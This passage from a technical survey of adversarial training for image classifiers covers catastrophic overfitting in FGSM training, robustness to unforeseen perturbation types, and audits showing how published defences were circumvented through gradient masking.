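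A collapsed network is the clearest example of a classifier that labels its training attack's examples correctly but resists few other attacks. It even classifies newly computed FGSM examples correctly, as long as they use the step size from training. Teymourian and colleagues tried other step sizes on a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, even though that is a smaller change in the same direction. They call this epsilon overfitting.

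### Random starts

Wong and colleagues found that moving each image to a random point within the limit before the FGSM step could prevent the collapse. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for up to 30 epochs at 8/255, then tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| FGSM training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| From the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| From the original image, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
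| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

"Fast Is Better Than Free" reports that PGD training on CIFAR-10 reached 50.7% accuracy against PGD attacks but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM training. To decide when to stop FGSM training early, the paper uses a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch.

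Training only on the corners of the permitted region, where every pixel changes by the full limit ε, does not cause the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by altering PGD training so that every pixel change ended at exactly +ε or −ε. The network still reached 50.6% accuracy under PGD, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. They were testing an earlier explanation that plain FGSM produces examples almost entirely at the corners, which leaves the network vulnerable inside the region, and that a random start would add examples from the interior.

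"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" argues that a random start helps mainly by making the overall change shorter. The start and the step partly cancel when they point in opposite directions, and clipping removes any excess over the limit when they point the same way. With a limit of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, the result is typically as long as a change of about 7/255 to every pixel. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for FGSM with a random start, with early stopping in both cases. Random starts raised the largest workable limit from 6/255 to 9/255 but did not prevent the failure, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again 0%.

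Smaller changes to the input can't be the whole explanation either. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) point out in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* that a later method prevents the collapse while making larger changes.

### How the loss bends

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to a loss of local linearity, which means that the loss stops being roughly a straight-line function of the pixels near each image. The mechanism works as follows:

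1. FGSM finds the worst change if the gradient is the same throughout the permitted region.
2. Early in training this is nearly true. In their CIFAR-10 run, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss before the collapse.
3. Each update lowers the loss at the FGSM examples. As Tramèr and colleagues had argued about one-step training on ImageNet, the weights can achieve this by bending the loss near each image instead of making the network robust.
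4. The FGSM examples then become almost harmless, and training stops correcting the errors that PGD finds.

Suppose that brightening certain pixels by four levels raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.6, and brightening them by eight raises it to 1.0. After a collapse, the loss might be 2.0 at four levels and 0.1 at eight. FGSM with a limit of eight jumps straight to the second point and records a loss of 0.1. PGD with steps of two levels stops near the first and records 2.0. (The numbers are invented.)

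To measure local linearity, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the input gradient at an image x with the gradient at a randomly shifted copy x + η:

gradient alignment = average of cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. During the collapse, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. An untrained network started at 0.85, which helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

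FGSM training can suddenly fail even in a small network. In a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, one filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Attempts to find particular filters responsible in deep networks were unsuccessful.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse at limits up to 32/255 but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. But *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three GradAlign runs at 16/255 that all ended at 0% accuracy under PGD. Differences in the training schedule or the weight of the penalty might explain the disagreement. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise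 Augmentation* (2022) reports that adding noise to the images also improves local linearity, without a penalty.

Remedies can also fail on other datasets. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, Teymourian and colleagues found that two methods that work on CIFAR-10 reached only about 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their own method, which shortens the attack step where the loss curves, reached 35.5%.

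### Features that are easy to learn

FGSM training stops working when the loss is no longer locally linear, but this doesn't explain why the loss becomes nonlinear. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data by adding a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with one pattern per class, and varying its strength. When the pattern was much weaker than the perturbation limit, the network did not use it. When it was much stronger, the pattern alone was enough to identify the class even under attack. When its strength was close to the limit, FGSM training collapsed at perturbation limits of 4/255 and 6/255, at which it did not collapse on the original images.

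Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then removed the patterns from the test images or swapped them between classes. Before the collapse, the network used both the picture and the pattern, as a PGD-trained network did, but afterwards it relied on the pattern alone, like a normally trained network. They concluded that the collapse is a shortcut that lets the network keep its FGSM loss low while using easy features that a stronger attack can manipulate.

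This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the data and the collapse followed. They got the same effect on other datasets and with a larger network. But ordinary photographs don't contain these artificial patterns, so the experiment does not identify which natural features play this role. Wei and colleagues found that a collapsed network had lost almost all the features shared between classes, which is consistent with a switch to simpler features. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, also attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts".

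### The collapse, batch by batch

Most studies test the network once per epoch, too rarely to show the order of events. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved the network's current weights and their running average every 100 batches.

At one test per epoch, accuracy under 10-step PGD simply fell from 45% to 0.5%. The saved checkpoints narrowed most of the fall to 100 batches:

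| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Clean accuracy rose during the collapse, so a developer who watched only clean and FGSM accuracy would have thought training was going well. In finer measurements, the cosine began to decline 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy fell. Teymourian and colleagues found a similar early warning by comparing the gradient the attack uses with the gradient at the attacked image, which takes almost no computation. In their example, this signal began to drop about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

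Images also lost their robustness at different times during the collapse. About 16% of the images that had been robust became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These images tended to have a smaller gap between the logit of the correct class and the next largest logit. Images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second training run.

After the collapse, the network's accuracy was 86% against a 3-step PGD attack, although the 10-step attack fooled it on most images. Each of the three steps was 2/255, so together they could move a pixel at most 6/255 from its value in the original image. This is gradient masking, and because of it a weak multi-step test can be as misleading as FGSM.

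Pan then asked how the training loss changes on the way to the collapsed network:

1. Take the averaged weights w̄ and the current weights w from the same moment.
2. Mix them as w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α running from 0 to 1.
3. At each mixture, rerun the training attack and compute the training loss.
4. Measure accuracy under 10-step PGD at the same mixture.

Across 12 pairs of checkpoints, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path. In the six pairs from after the collapse, accuracy under PGD lost 69% to 77% of its value, and the steep part of the drop began at an α of about 0.6 to 0.8. Pan concluded that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift.

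The loss may be less flat than the percentage suggests. Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4. If the measured loss included it, then under the usual formula even a perfect classifier would have a loss of about 1.44, and one that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.30. For a loss of 1.9, a 7.5% change is about a sixth of the range between those two values. Pan also reran FGSM at every mixture, so near the collapsed end the loss came from an attack that no longer worked. The earlier account of local linearity predicts a low loss there too.

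### Resetting to the averaged weights

The averaged network kept an accuracy of 44% to 46% under PGD throughout the collapse, partly because it still consisted mostly of weights from before the collapse. With the averaging rate that Pan used, the latest 100 batches supply only 5% of the average. In 11 earlier CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged network also collapsed in four, 6 to 24 epochs later, and did not collapse before the end of training in the other seven.

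Pan's remedy replaces the current weights with the average when accuracy drops:

1. After each epoch, measure accuracy under 10-step PGD on 1,000 held-out training images.
2. If it is more than eight points below the best so far, copy the averaged weights into the network.
3. Wait at least three epochs between resets, and allow no more than five.

Healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points, while the first bad epoch of every observed collapse dipped by at least 9.6, so a threshold of eight points separates them. In one run, resetting at the eight-point threshold led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. A ten-point threshold delayed the reset by one epoch, when the average already contained damaged weights, and the final accuracy was 7.9%. Resetting at a fixed epoch just before the collapse gave 50.0%, which shows that the averaged weights themselves made recovery possible.

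The evidence that resets prevent collapse in general is weaker. Pan combined them with a stronger one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four runs collapsed without resets and none collapsed with them, but only one run triggered any resets. The other run that had collapsed without them survived this time without triggering one. Pan notes that small changes to the code alter the random numbers and therefore which runs collapse. Even with no collapses in four runs, the true collapse rate could be as high as 53%.

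For plain FGSM training, the remedy does no better than the averaged weights alone, with about 38% accuracy under AutoAttack. According to Pan, this is because the drift there has a consistent direction and eventually moves the average too. Accuracy on held-out images can also fail to reveal a collapse. One network kept 59% accuracy on them under 10-step PGD, while its accuracy on test images under 50-step PGD fell to 25.6%.

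### The comparison with a backdoor

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network learns to return a chosen class whenever the pattern appears. A related technique makes data "unlearnable" by adding label-linked patterns to every image, so a network learns the patterns and does badly on clean images. Zhao and colleagues argue that catastrophic overfitting is a weaker version of this, with the FGSM perturbation as the trigger. The idea resembles label leaking, except that the network also loses its resistance to PGD.

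Their main test used FGSM training with random starts on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. The network collapsed, with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. They then averaged the FGSM sign patterns within each class and added a loss term that discouraged patterns close to their class average. With this term, the network did not collapse and finished with 44.2% accuracy under FGSM and 34.0% under 10-step PGD.

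The result fits the trigger account, but a term that changes the gradients might prevent a collapse for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues also report a measurement that is hard to reconcile with the account. The perturbations for different classes formed separate groups in a healthy network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one. A trigger that identifies the class should make them easier to tell apart. They interpret the overlap as a sign that attacked images take a separate pathway through the network, and suggest that for one of the training methods the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation.

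They also found that collapsed networks had some weights far from their layer's average. Penalising these outliers kept all three runs stable at 16/255. On unlearnable data, the same penalty raised clean accuracy from 17.5% to 86.7% when the added patterns were limited to 4/255, but accuracy reached only 46.6% at 8/255. One epoch of training on clean images could also repair a collapsed network, but the collapse tended to return when FGSM training continued.

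### Starting from a robust network

FGSM training is much more stable when the network is already robust. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) started with a Swin transformer, an image network, that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on Caltech256, a smaller collection of photographs, using either FGSM or 7-step PGD.

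With all the weights updated, FGSM fine-tuning's best accuracy under PGD was only 0.3 points lower than PGD fine-tuning's at 8/255. The gap was 3.2 points at 12/255, where overfitting began, and 10 points at 16/255. With only the final layer trained, FGSM did not collapse even at 32/255. Across five datasets and four ways of fine-tuning, FGSM averaged 1.4 points below PGD at 8/255 and took a quarter of the time. AutoAttack gave similar results on the two datasets tested with it. Random starts and GradAlign did not help.

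These results do not show that FGSM alone can produce a robust network, because the starting network was already robust. When Zhao and Bagchi trained a network from scratch at 8/255, it collapsed. That network was a ResNet-50 rather than a Swin transformer, so some of the stability might come from the architecture.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

In all these accounts, FGSM stops finding damaging changes, and the network can then keep its training loss low without being robust. The accounts differ on what moves the weights into that state. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues describe a shortcut that training rewards, whereas Pan describes drift that training fails to correct. Pan's three plain FGSM runs all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. That is hard to explain by random drift alone, and it fits the consistent direction that Pan concedes for this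 kind of training. Restarting many times from one healthy checkpoint, with the batches in a different order each time, would show how much of the timing is chance.

If the trigger account is right and the perturbations contain a pattern for each class, adding the average "cat" pattern to new pictures of trucks should make a collapsed network classify them as cats more often, and should have much less effect on a healthy network.

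The accounts also differ on where in the network the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues suspect the outlier weights. Pan restored the groups of weights that had changed most, about a fifth of them, to their earlier values. Accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Restoring only the outliers would test Zhao and colleagues' idea more directly.

Fine-tuning the same Swin transformer with FGSM from ordinary ImageNet weights, with everything else unchanged, would show whether training is stable because the network is already robust or simply because it is pretrained. If only the robust network stays stable, researchers could then measure whether its gradient alignment or its existing features better predict which runs collapse.

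## Tests with perturbations not used in training

PGD training makes a network more resistant to changes within one region around each image, such as all changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. An attacker does not have to stay inside that region, so resistance to these changes does not show that a classifier correctly labels any given adversarial example. The attacker can keep the same norm and raise the limit, or switch norms and change a few pixels a lot instead of every pixel a little. Norms also describe some changes badly, such as rotating the image, shifting its colours or covering part of it with a patch. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can alter thousands of colour values, although people barely notice.

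Training on a mixture of FGSM, PGD and CW examples adds less variety than it seems to. FGSM, PGD and the margin-loss version of CW search the same region when they use the same norm and perturbation limit. The original CW attack measures changes by L2 distance, but it also only adds small amounts to pixel values.

### The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at an L∞ limit of 0.3 and saw its accuracy drop sharply just above that. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, measured the network's accuracy as 88% at 0.3 and 50% at 0.34, the median change needed to fool it. Their own classifier, which models how each digit is drawn and rounds pixels to black or white, scored 77% at 0.3 but had a median of 0.44, so it was more accurate than the first network at 0.35.

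The results under L2 changes needed a larger correction. Mądry and colleagues attacked the network with an L2 version of PGD and reported quite good accuracy even at a limit of 4.5, where the changes are large enough to confuse people. Schott and colleagues repeated the test with more attacks, including the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the network already mislabels and moves it towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. The median L2 distances were:

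| Attack | Ordinary network | Network of Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| L2 PGD | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| DeepFool | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Best attack for each image | 1.1 | 1.4 |

L∞ training had therefore added very little L2 robustness. It had also reduced L0 robustness, since changing four pixels was typically enough to fool the network, compared with nine for the ordinary network. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, had already fooled the network with changes that exceeded the L∞ limit but were hard to see. Stopping gradient attacks too early also inflated the measured distances. For one image, *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) reports a distance of 4.4 after 1,000 steps and 2.1 after 10,000.

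Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced the error to the network's thresholding filters:

1. The filters output zero for any pixel below a threshold of about 0.3.
2. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an L∞ attack limited to 0.3 cannot lift them over the threshold.
3. An L2 attack can lift a few pixels much further, which would change the output.
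4. Until a pixel crosses the threshold, its gradient through these filters is zero, so PGD gets no sign that brightening it would help.

This is gradient masking, which also makes CW less effective. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a similar MNIST network and attacked it at an L2 limit of 2. Its accuracy was 79.6% under CW, 68.8% under PGD and 18.2% under the Boundary Attack. Accuracy fell to 13.6% when an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack tried.

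### CIFAR-10 under three norms

Maini and colleagues also trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with PGD under one norm at a time. One of the norms was L1, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. An L1 limit of 12 lets an attacker move a dozen colour values from one extreme to the other. In the table, "all" counts an image only if the network withstood every attack in every norm:

| Training norm | Clean | L∞, limit 0.03 | L2, limit 0.5 | L1, limit 12 | All |
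|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

The L∞-trained network did well under L2 attacks, where gradient attacks and the Boundary Attack gave similar accuracies, so there was no sign of the masking seen on MNIST. The network's accuracy varied only between about 50% and 57% across L∞ attacks, but switching to L1 attacks lowered it by about 35 points. The L1-trained network was not robust even to L1 attacks. It scored 69.1% under L1 PGD, the attack used to train it, but 8.4% under an attack that adds random noise and then removes the parts not needed to cause an error.

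Newer networks are still vulnerable to L1 perturbations. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports tests of ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Their accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 points below their L∞ accuracy, and their worst-case accuracy across the norms was 23.5 points below.

### Why two norms can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some tasks no classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 changes. The following example uses their structure with invented numbers. Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.02 times the label, with random noise of standard deviation 1.

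A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. An L∞ change of 0.04 cannot alter its answer, but an L1 change of 2 can, by flipping the feature from 1 to −1. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right about 98% of the time, since the sum averages 200 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 100. An L1 change of 2 moves the sum by at most 2, but an L∞ change of 0.04 can move it by 400.

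Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't help:

1. Take an input with label +1 and subtract 0.04 from every weak feature. The weak features now look like those of a −1 input, while the strong feature still suggests +1.
2. Take an input with label −1 and flip its strong feature, an L1 change of 2. The strong feature now suggests +1, while the weak features still suggest −1.
3. The L∞ attack and the L1 attack have produced inputs with exactly the same distribution but opposite labels. Any classifier's error rates on the two must add up to 100%.

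The error rate averaged over the L∞ and L1 attacks is thus at least 50%, no better than always answering +1. Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly identical result for L∞ changes and rotations. In this model, a rotation hides the strong feature by moving it to another position.

The theorem concerns artificial data and doesn't show that the same trade-off exists for photographs. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that real networks rely on features with similar statistics. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, an L∞-trained network had 71.0% accuracy against L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, but only about 9% when an attacker could rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to three pixels.

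### Training on several attacks

Tramèr and Boneh tested two ways to train a model against several types of perturbation. Both run every attack on each image, so the computation grows with the number of attacks. The "max" strategy then trains only on the adversarial example with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of them and averages their losses.

Multi steepest descent (MSD), the method of Maini and colleagues, builds one perturbation and chooses a norm at every step:

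1. Compute the input gradient g at the current perturbation δᵗ.
2. Work out a step vₚ for each norm p. The L∞ step is α·sign(g) and the L2 step is α·g/‖g‖₂. The L1 step changes only the pixel values with the largest gradients, between 5 and 20 of them in practice. Each norm has its own step size α.
3. Take each step separately and project the result back within that norm's limit: δₚ = Πₚ(δᵗ + vₚ).
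4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss as δᵗ⁺¹, and repeat.

The norms share one gradient, so a step needs three extra loss calculations but not three backward passes. The perturbation can also follow one norm for a while and then another, which separate attacks cannot do. On CIFAR-10, with the same network and limits as in the table above, the results were:

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All |
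|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with L∞ training alone, MSD lost 2.7 points of accuracy under L∞ attacks and 2.2 points of clean accuracy, but tripled accuracy under all the attacks together. The loss under L∞ attacks was much larger on MNIST, where accuracy fell from 90.3% to 62.7%, and accuracy under all the attacks together was 58.4%. The thresholding that protects a digit classifier from L∞ changes leaves it vulnerable to L1 and L2 changes. Max and avg were harder to tune than MSD. On MNIST, max passed 40% accuracy in only a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, whereas MSD passed 50% in about 40% of them.

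These figures depend heavily on the test. The same MSD network for MNIST scored 65.2% instead of 58.4% when Maini and colleagues used a smaller set of attacks and did not restart them from new random points.

Even a network that withstands each kind of change separately can be less accurate when an attacker mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network with the max strategy on L∞ changes and rotations, and it had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one of the two. Combining a smaller rotation with a smaller L∞ change lowered this to 56.0%. For a network trained on L∞ and L1 changes, mixing the two lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

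Recent methods have made modest gains on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a network with several expert parts and a router that chooses among them for each image. The network's accuracy under all three norms was 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD, and 39.7% on ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet), compared with 35.8%. On CIFAR-10, *S2O* (2026) reports a new best result for the three norms together, using a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights.

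Papers usually call this combined figure "union accuracy", but *Generalist++* (2025) uses the term for the average of the L∞ and L2 accuracies. A network with accuracies of 40% and 60% would score 50% by that definition, although it could classify at most 40% of images correctly under both types of perturbation.

### Attacks held out of training

MSD, max and avg all assume that the developer knows which kinds of perturbation to expect. Maini and colleagues briefly tested MSD on an unexpected kind by leaving L2 attacks out of training on MNIST. Accuracy under L2 PGD fell by only 2%, but thresholding filters can make L2 PGD less effective, and L2 is closely related to the two norms that stayed in training.

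Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, held out more varied attacks. They trained ImageNet-100 networks on L∞ or L2 changes and tested them on six others:

- L1 changes;
- elastic warping, which shifts pixels smoothly;
- changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores;
- fog;
- snow;
- Gabor noise, a pattern of stripes.

The fog, snow and stripes are optimised to cause errors, so they are much harder for a classifier than random weather effects. The L1 and JPEG attacks are more similar to the attacks used in training than the others are. The JPEG attack, for example, also uses an L∞ limit, but applies it to frequencies instead of pixels.

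Kang and colleagues scored a network by adding up its accuracy at six strengths of an attack, dividing by the best accuracies that training on that attack had achieved, and multiplying by 100. A score of 50 therefore means half the accuracy of specialised networks, not 50% accuracy. Averaged over the six held-out attacks, the results included:

| Training | Score under L∞ attacks | Average score under held-out attacks |
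|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, best limit | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2 together, best limits | 81.5 | 50.9 |

L∞ training transferred to other attacks, but raising its limit from 4/255 to 32/255 improved the L∞ score and lowered the score under the held-out attacks. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would therefore have chosen the network that did worse under the held-out ones. Adding L∞ to L2 training doubled the computation and gained 0.2 points. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and uses no attack, raised the average from 13.2 to 23.2 for a ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet. A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) presents nineteen attacks not defined by norms, eighteen of them new.

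In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 published CIFAR-10 defences against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Three of the attacks used the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. A fourth limited perceptual distance, which uses a neural network's internal responses to estimate how different two images look. The other five shifted colours, moved pixels slightly, warped the image or changed its JPEG frequencies in one of two ways. None of the defences had trained on those five, and many had trained on only one norm.

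The score also compares each network with ones trained directly on the attack. The best average over all 180 tests was 67.8, for a network trained on all three norms with extra data. A network trained only on L2 perturbations, with a million synthetic images, came second with 65.4. The three-norm method without extra data scored 63.5, so the extra data may have mattered as much as the extra norms.

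When each network was scored on its worst attack, the highest score was only 3.3, for a network trained on perceptual distance. Its accuracy under that attack was therefore at most 3.3%, whereas guessing among ten classes would give 10%. This measure is severe because a single attack at a single strength determines it, but the networks were weak at other strengths too. Averaged over all 20 strengths, no defence scored above 38.5 under elastic warping or 50.4 under small pixel movements. In separate experiments with training on perceptual distance, more epochs raised the average score but lowered the worst one, because resistance to elastic warping declined.

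Adding such attacks to the training mixture can reduce robustness to other attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes an experiment in which an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network was trained for three more epochs on one of 21 attacks at a time, then tested against all of them. Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, such as colour shifts and rotations, but training on most of the semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-limited ones. Three epochs are too few to show how robust a network would be after longer training on a mixture.

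## Audits of published defences

The people who build a defence usually choose the first attacks it is tested against. In an audit, other researchers study the finished defence and design an attack specifically for it, called an adaptive attack. They know everything about the defence but must stay within the perturbation limit its developers claimed. The developers claim that no attack within this limit works, so one successful attack is enough to disprove the claim.

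### How a defence can spoil its gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published the best-known audit, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, in 2018. They examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' developers had argued, but not proved, that their methods withstood white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. In these seven, the masking came from the design of the defence, whereas in FGSM training the network learns it. Athalye and colleagues called this "obfuscated gradients" and found three kinds.

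Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the defence has no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become six ones followed by four zeros. Since a small change to the pixel leaves the code the same, the gradient is zero. Auditors can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence to compute the output but replaces the part without a usable derivative with a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. For thermometer encoding, the substitute is a ramp instead of a step. For a filter that barely changes the image, auditors can often compute the gradient as if the filter did nothing.

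Rounding errors can also shatter gradients unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary networks for voting data. The networks' outputs had often reached a confidence of exactly 1, and a modified loss function solved the problem.

A defence that randomly changes the image or the network each time it runs produces stochastic gradients, so a single gradient describes only one random draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many draws.

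Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence passes the image through a very long chain of computations, such as a generative model that repeatedly adjusts the image to remove perturbations. The gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. An auditor can use BPDA here too, or search only among images that the defence would leave unchanged.

With these techniques, Athalye and colleagues completely circumvented six of the seven defences. The table shows those for which they compared their result with an earlier accuracy under attack:

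| Defence | Kind of gradient problem | Earlier accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as compression and patching | Shattered, stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which uses a generative model | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

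The paper that proposed random resizing had dismissed an attack over more random choices as computationally impossible. The seventh defence, Defense-GAN, was only partly broken, by an attack that succeeded on 45% of MNIST images.

The other two of the nine defences were forms of adversarial training, and neither relied on masking. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), which did not contradict their claims. Cascade adversarial training, which adds stored examples from an earlier network to one-step training, also performed consistently with its claim, but that claim was much weaker. Cascade training had about 15% accuracy at half that limit, while PGD training exceeded 70%.

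Thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse, lowering accuracy on adversarial inputs to 30%, well below the 47% that PGD training reached alone. The attack used in training worked poorly against the encoding, so the network never learned to resist a better one.

Athalye and colleagues also recommended counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, as in the earlier example with ten images. This suits audits because adding an attack can lower the score but never raise it. Even a weak attack improves the estimate if it fools the model on an image that the main attack did not.

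### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack by their own authors, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) audited thirteen of these defences from three leading conferences and circumvented every one. Twelve of the teams behind the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues had picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for defences in general, but they did not drop any after seeing the outcome.

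Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for the audit. The researchers who proposed the defences had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were usually simpler than those in the original evaluations, and stayed close to plain gradient steps on a well-chosen loss.

One of the thirteen defences shows why the choice of loss matters, and why PGD and CW examples are a poor sample of what an attacker can do. It tries to detect adversarial images by adding random noise and checking whether the logits shift unusually far. Its reported detection rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 71.4%. Both PGD and CW examples are unusual in ways the defence can detect. PGD keeps raising the loss, so its examples have abnormally high confidence in the wrong class, and CW examples lie so close to a boundary that noise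 easily changes their label.

Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to match the attacked image's logits to those of an ordinary image from another class. The resulting images always fooled the classifier, and the detector flagged only 17% of them with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the attack was also averaged over the noise, the detector flagged none of them, fewer than it flagged among ordinary images.

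A second defence, built from generative models, was so random that it mislabelled the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit an image repeatedly until the classifier mislabelled it.

### The case of k-winners-take-all

Most image networks set each layer's negative outputs to zero. The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) defence instead keeps only the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. The version that Tramèr and colleagues audited keeps a tenth of them. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, making the logits jump. The designers intended these jumps to destroy the gradients that attacks follow. They reported accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 of 13.1% for a normally trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one.

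The designers' test had several weaknesses. They ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. They assumed that the strongest black-box attack was to transfer examples from a separately trained copy of the network. But two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally, and even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of 50% accuracy. The designers did not try attacks that query the defended network itself.

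Their own results also suggested that the L∞ attacks were not working properly. CW and DeepFool minimise the L2 length of a change, so they should be much worse than PGD at staying within an L∞ limit. Yet accuracy under them was often within a few points of accuracy under the L∞ attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the gap between the correct logit and the largest other logit along a random direction. The gap stayed roughly constant over short stretches and jumped between them, even though the plot covered input changes of no more than 0.1%. A gradient contains no information about these jumps because it describes only the current stretch.

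An invented example shows how misleading the gradient can be. Suppose that over every 0.01 an attacker moves forwards, the loss falls by 0.005 and then jumps up by 0.015. The gradient is negative almost everywhere, so an attack that follows it moves backwards. But moving forwards by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.1, so comparing the loss at points that far apart reveals the upward trend.

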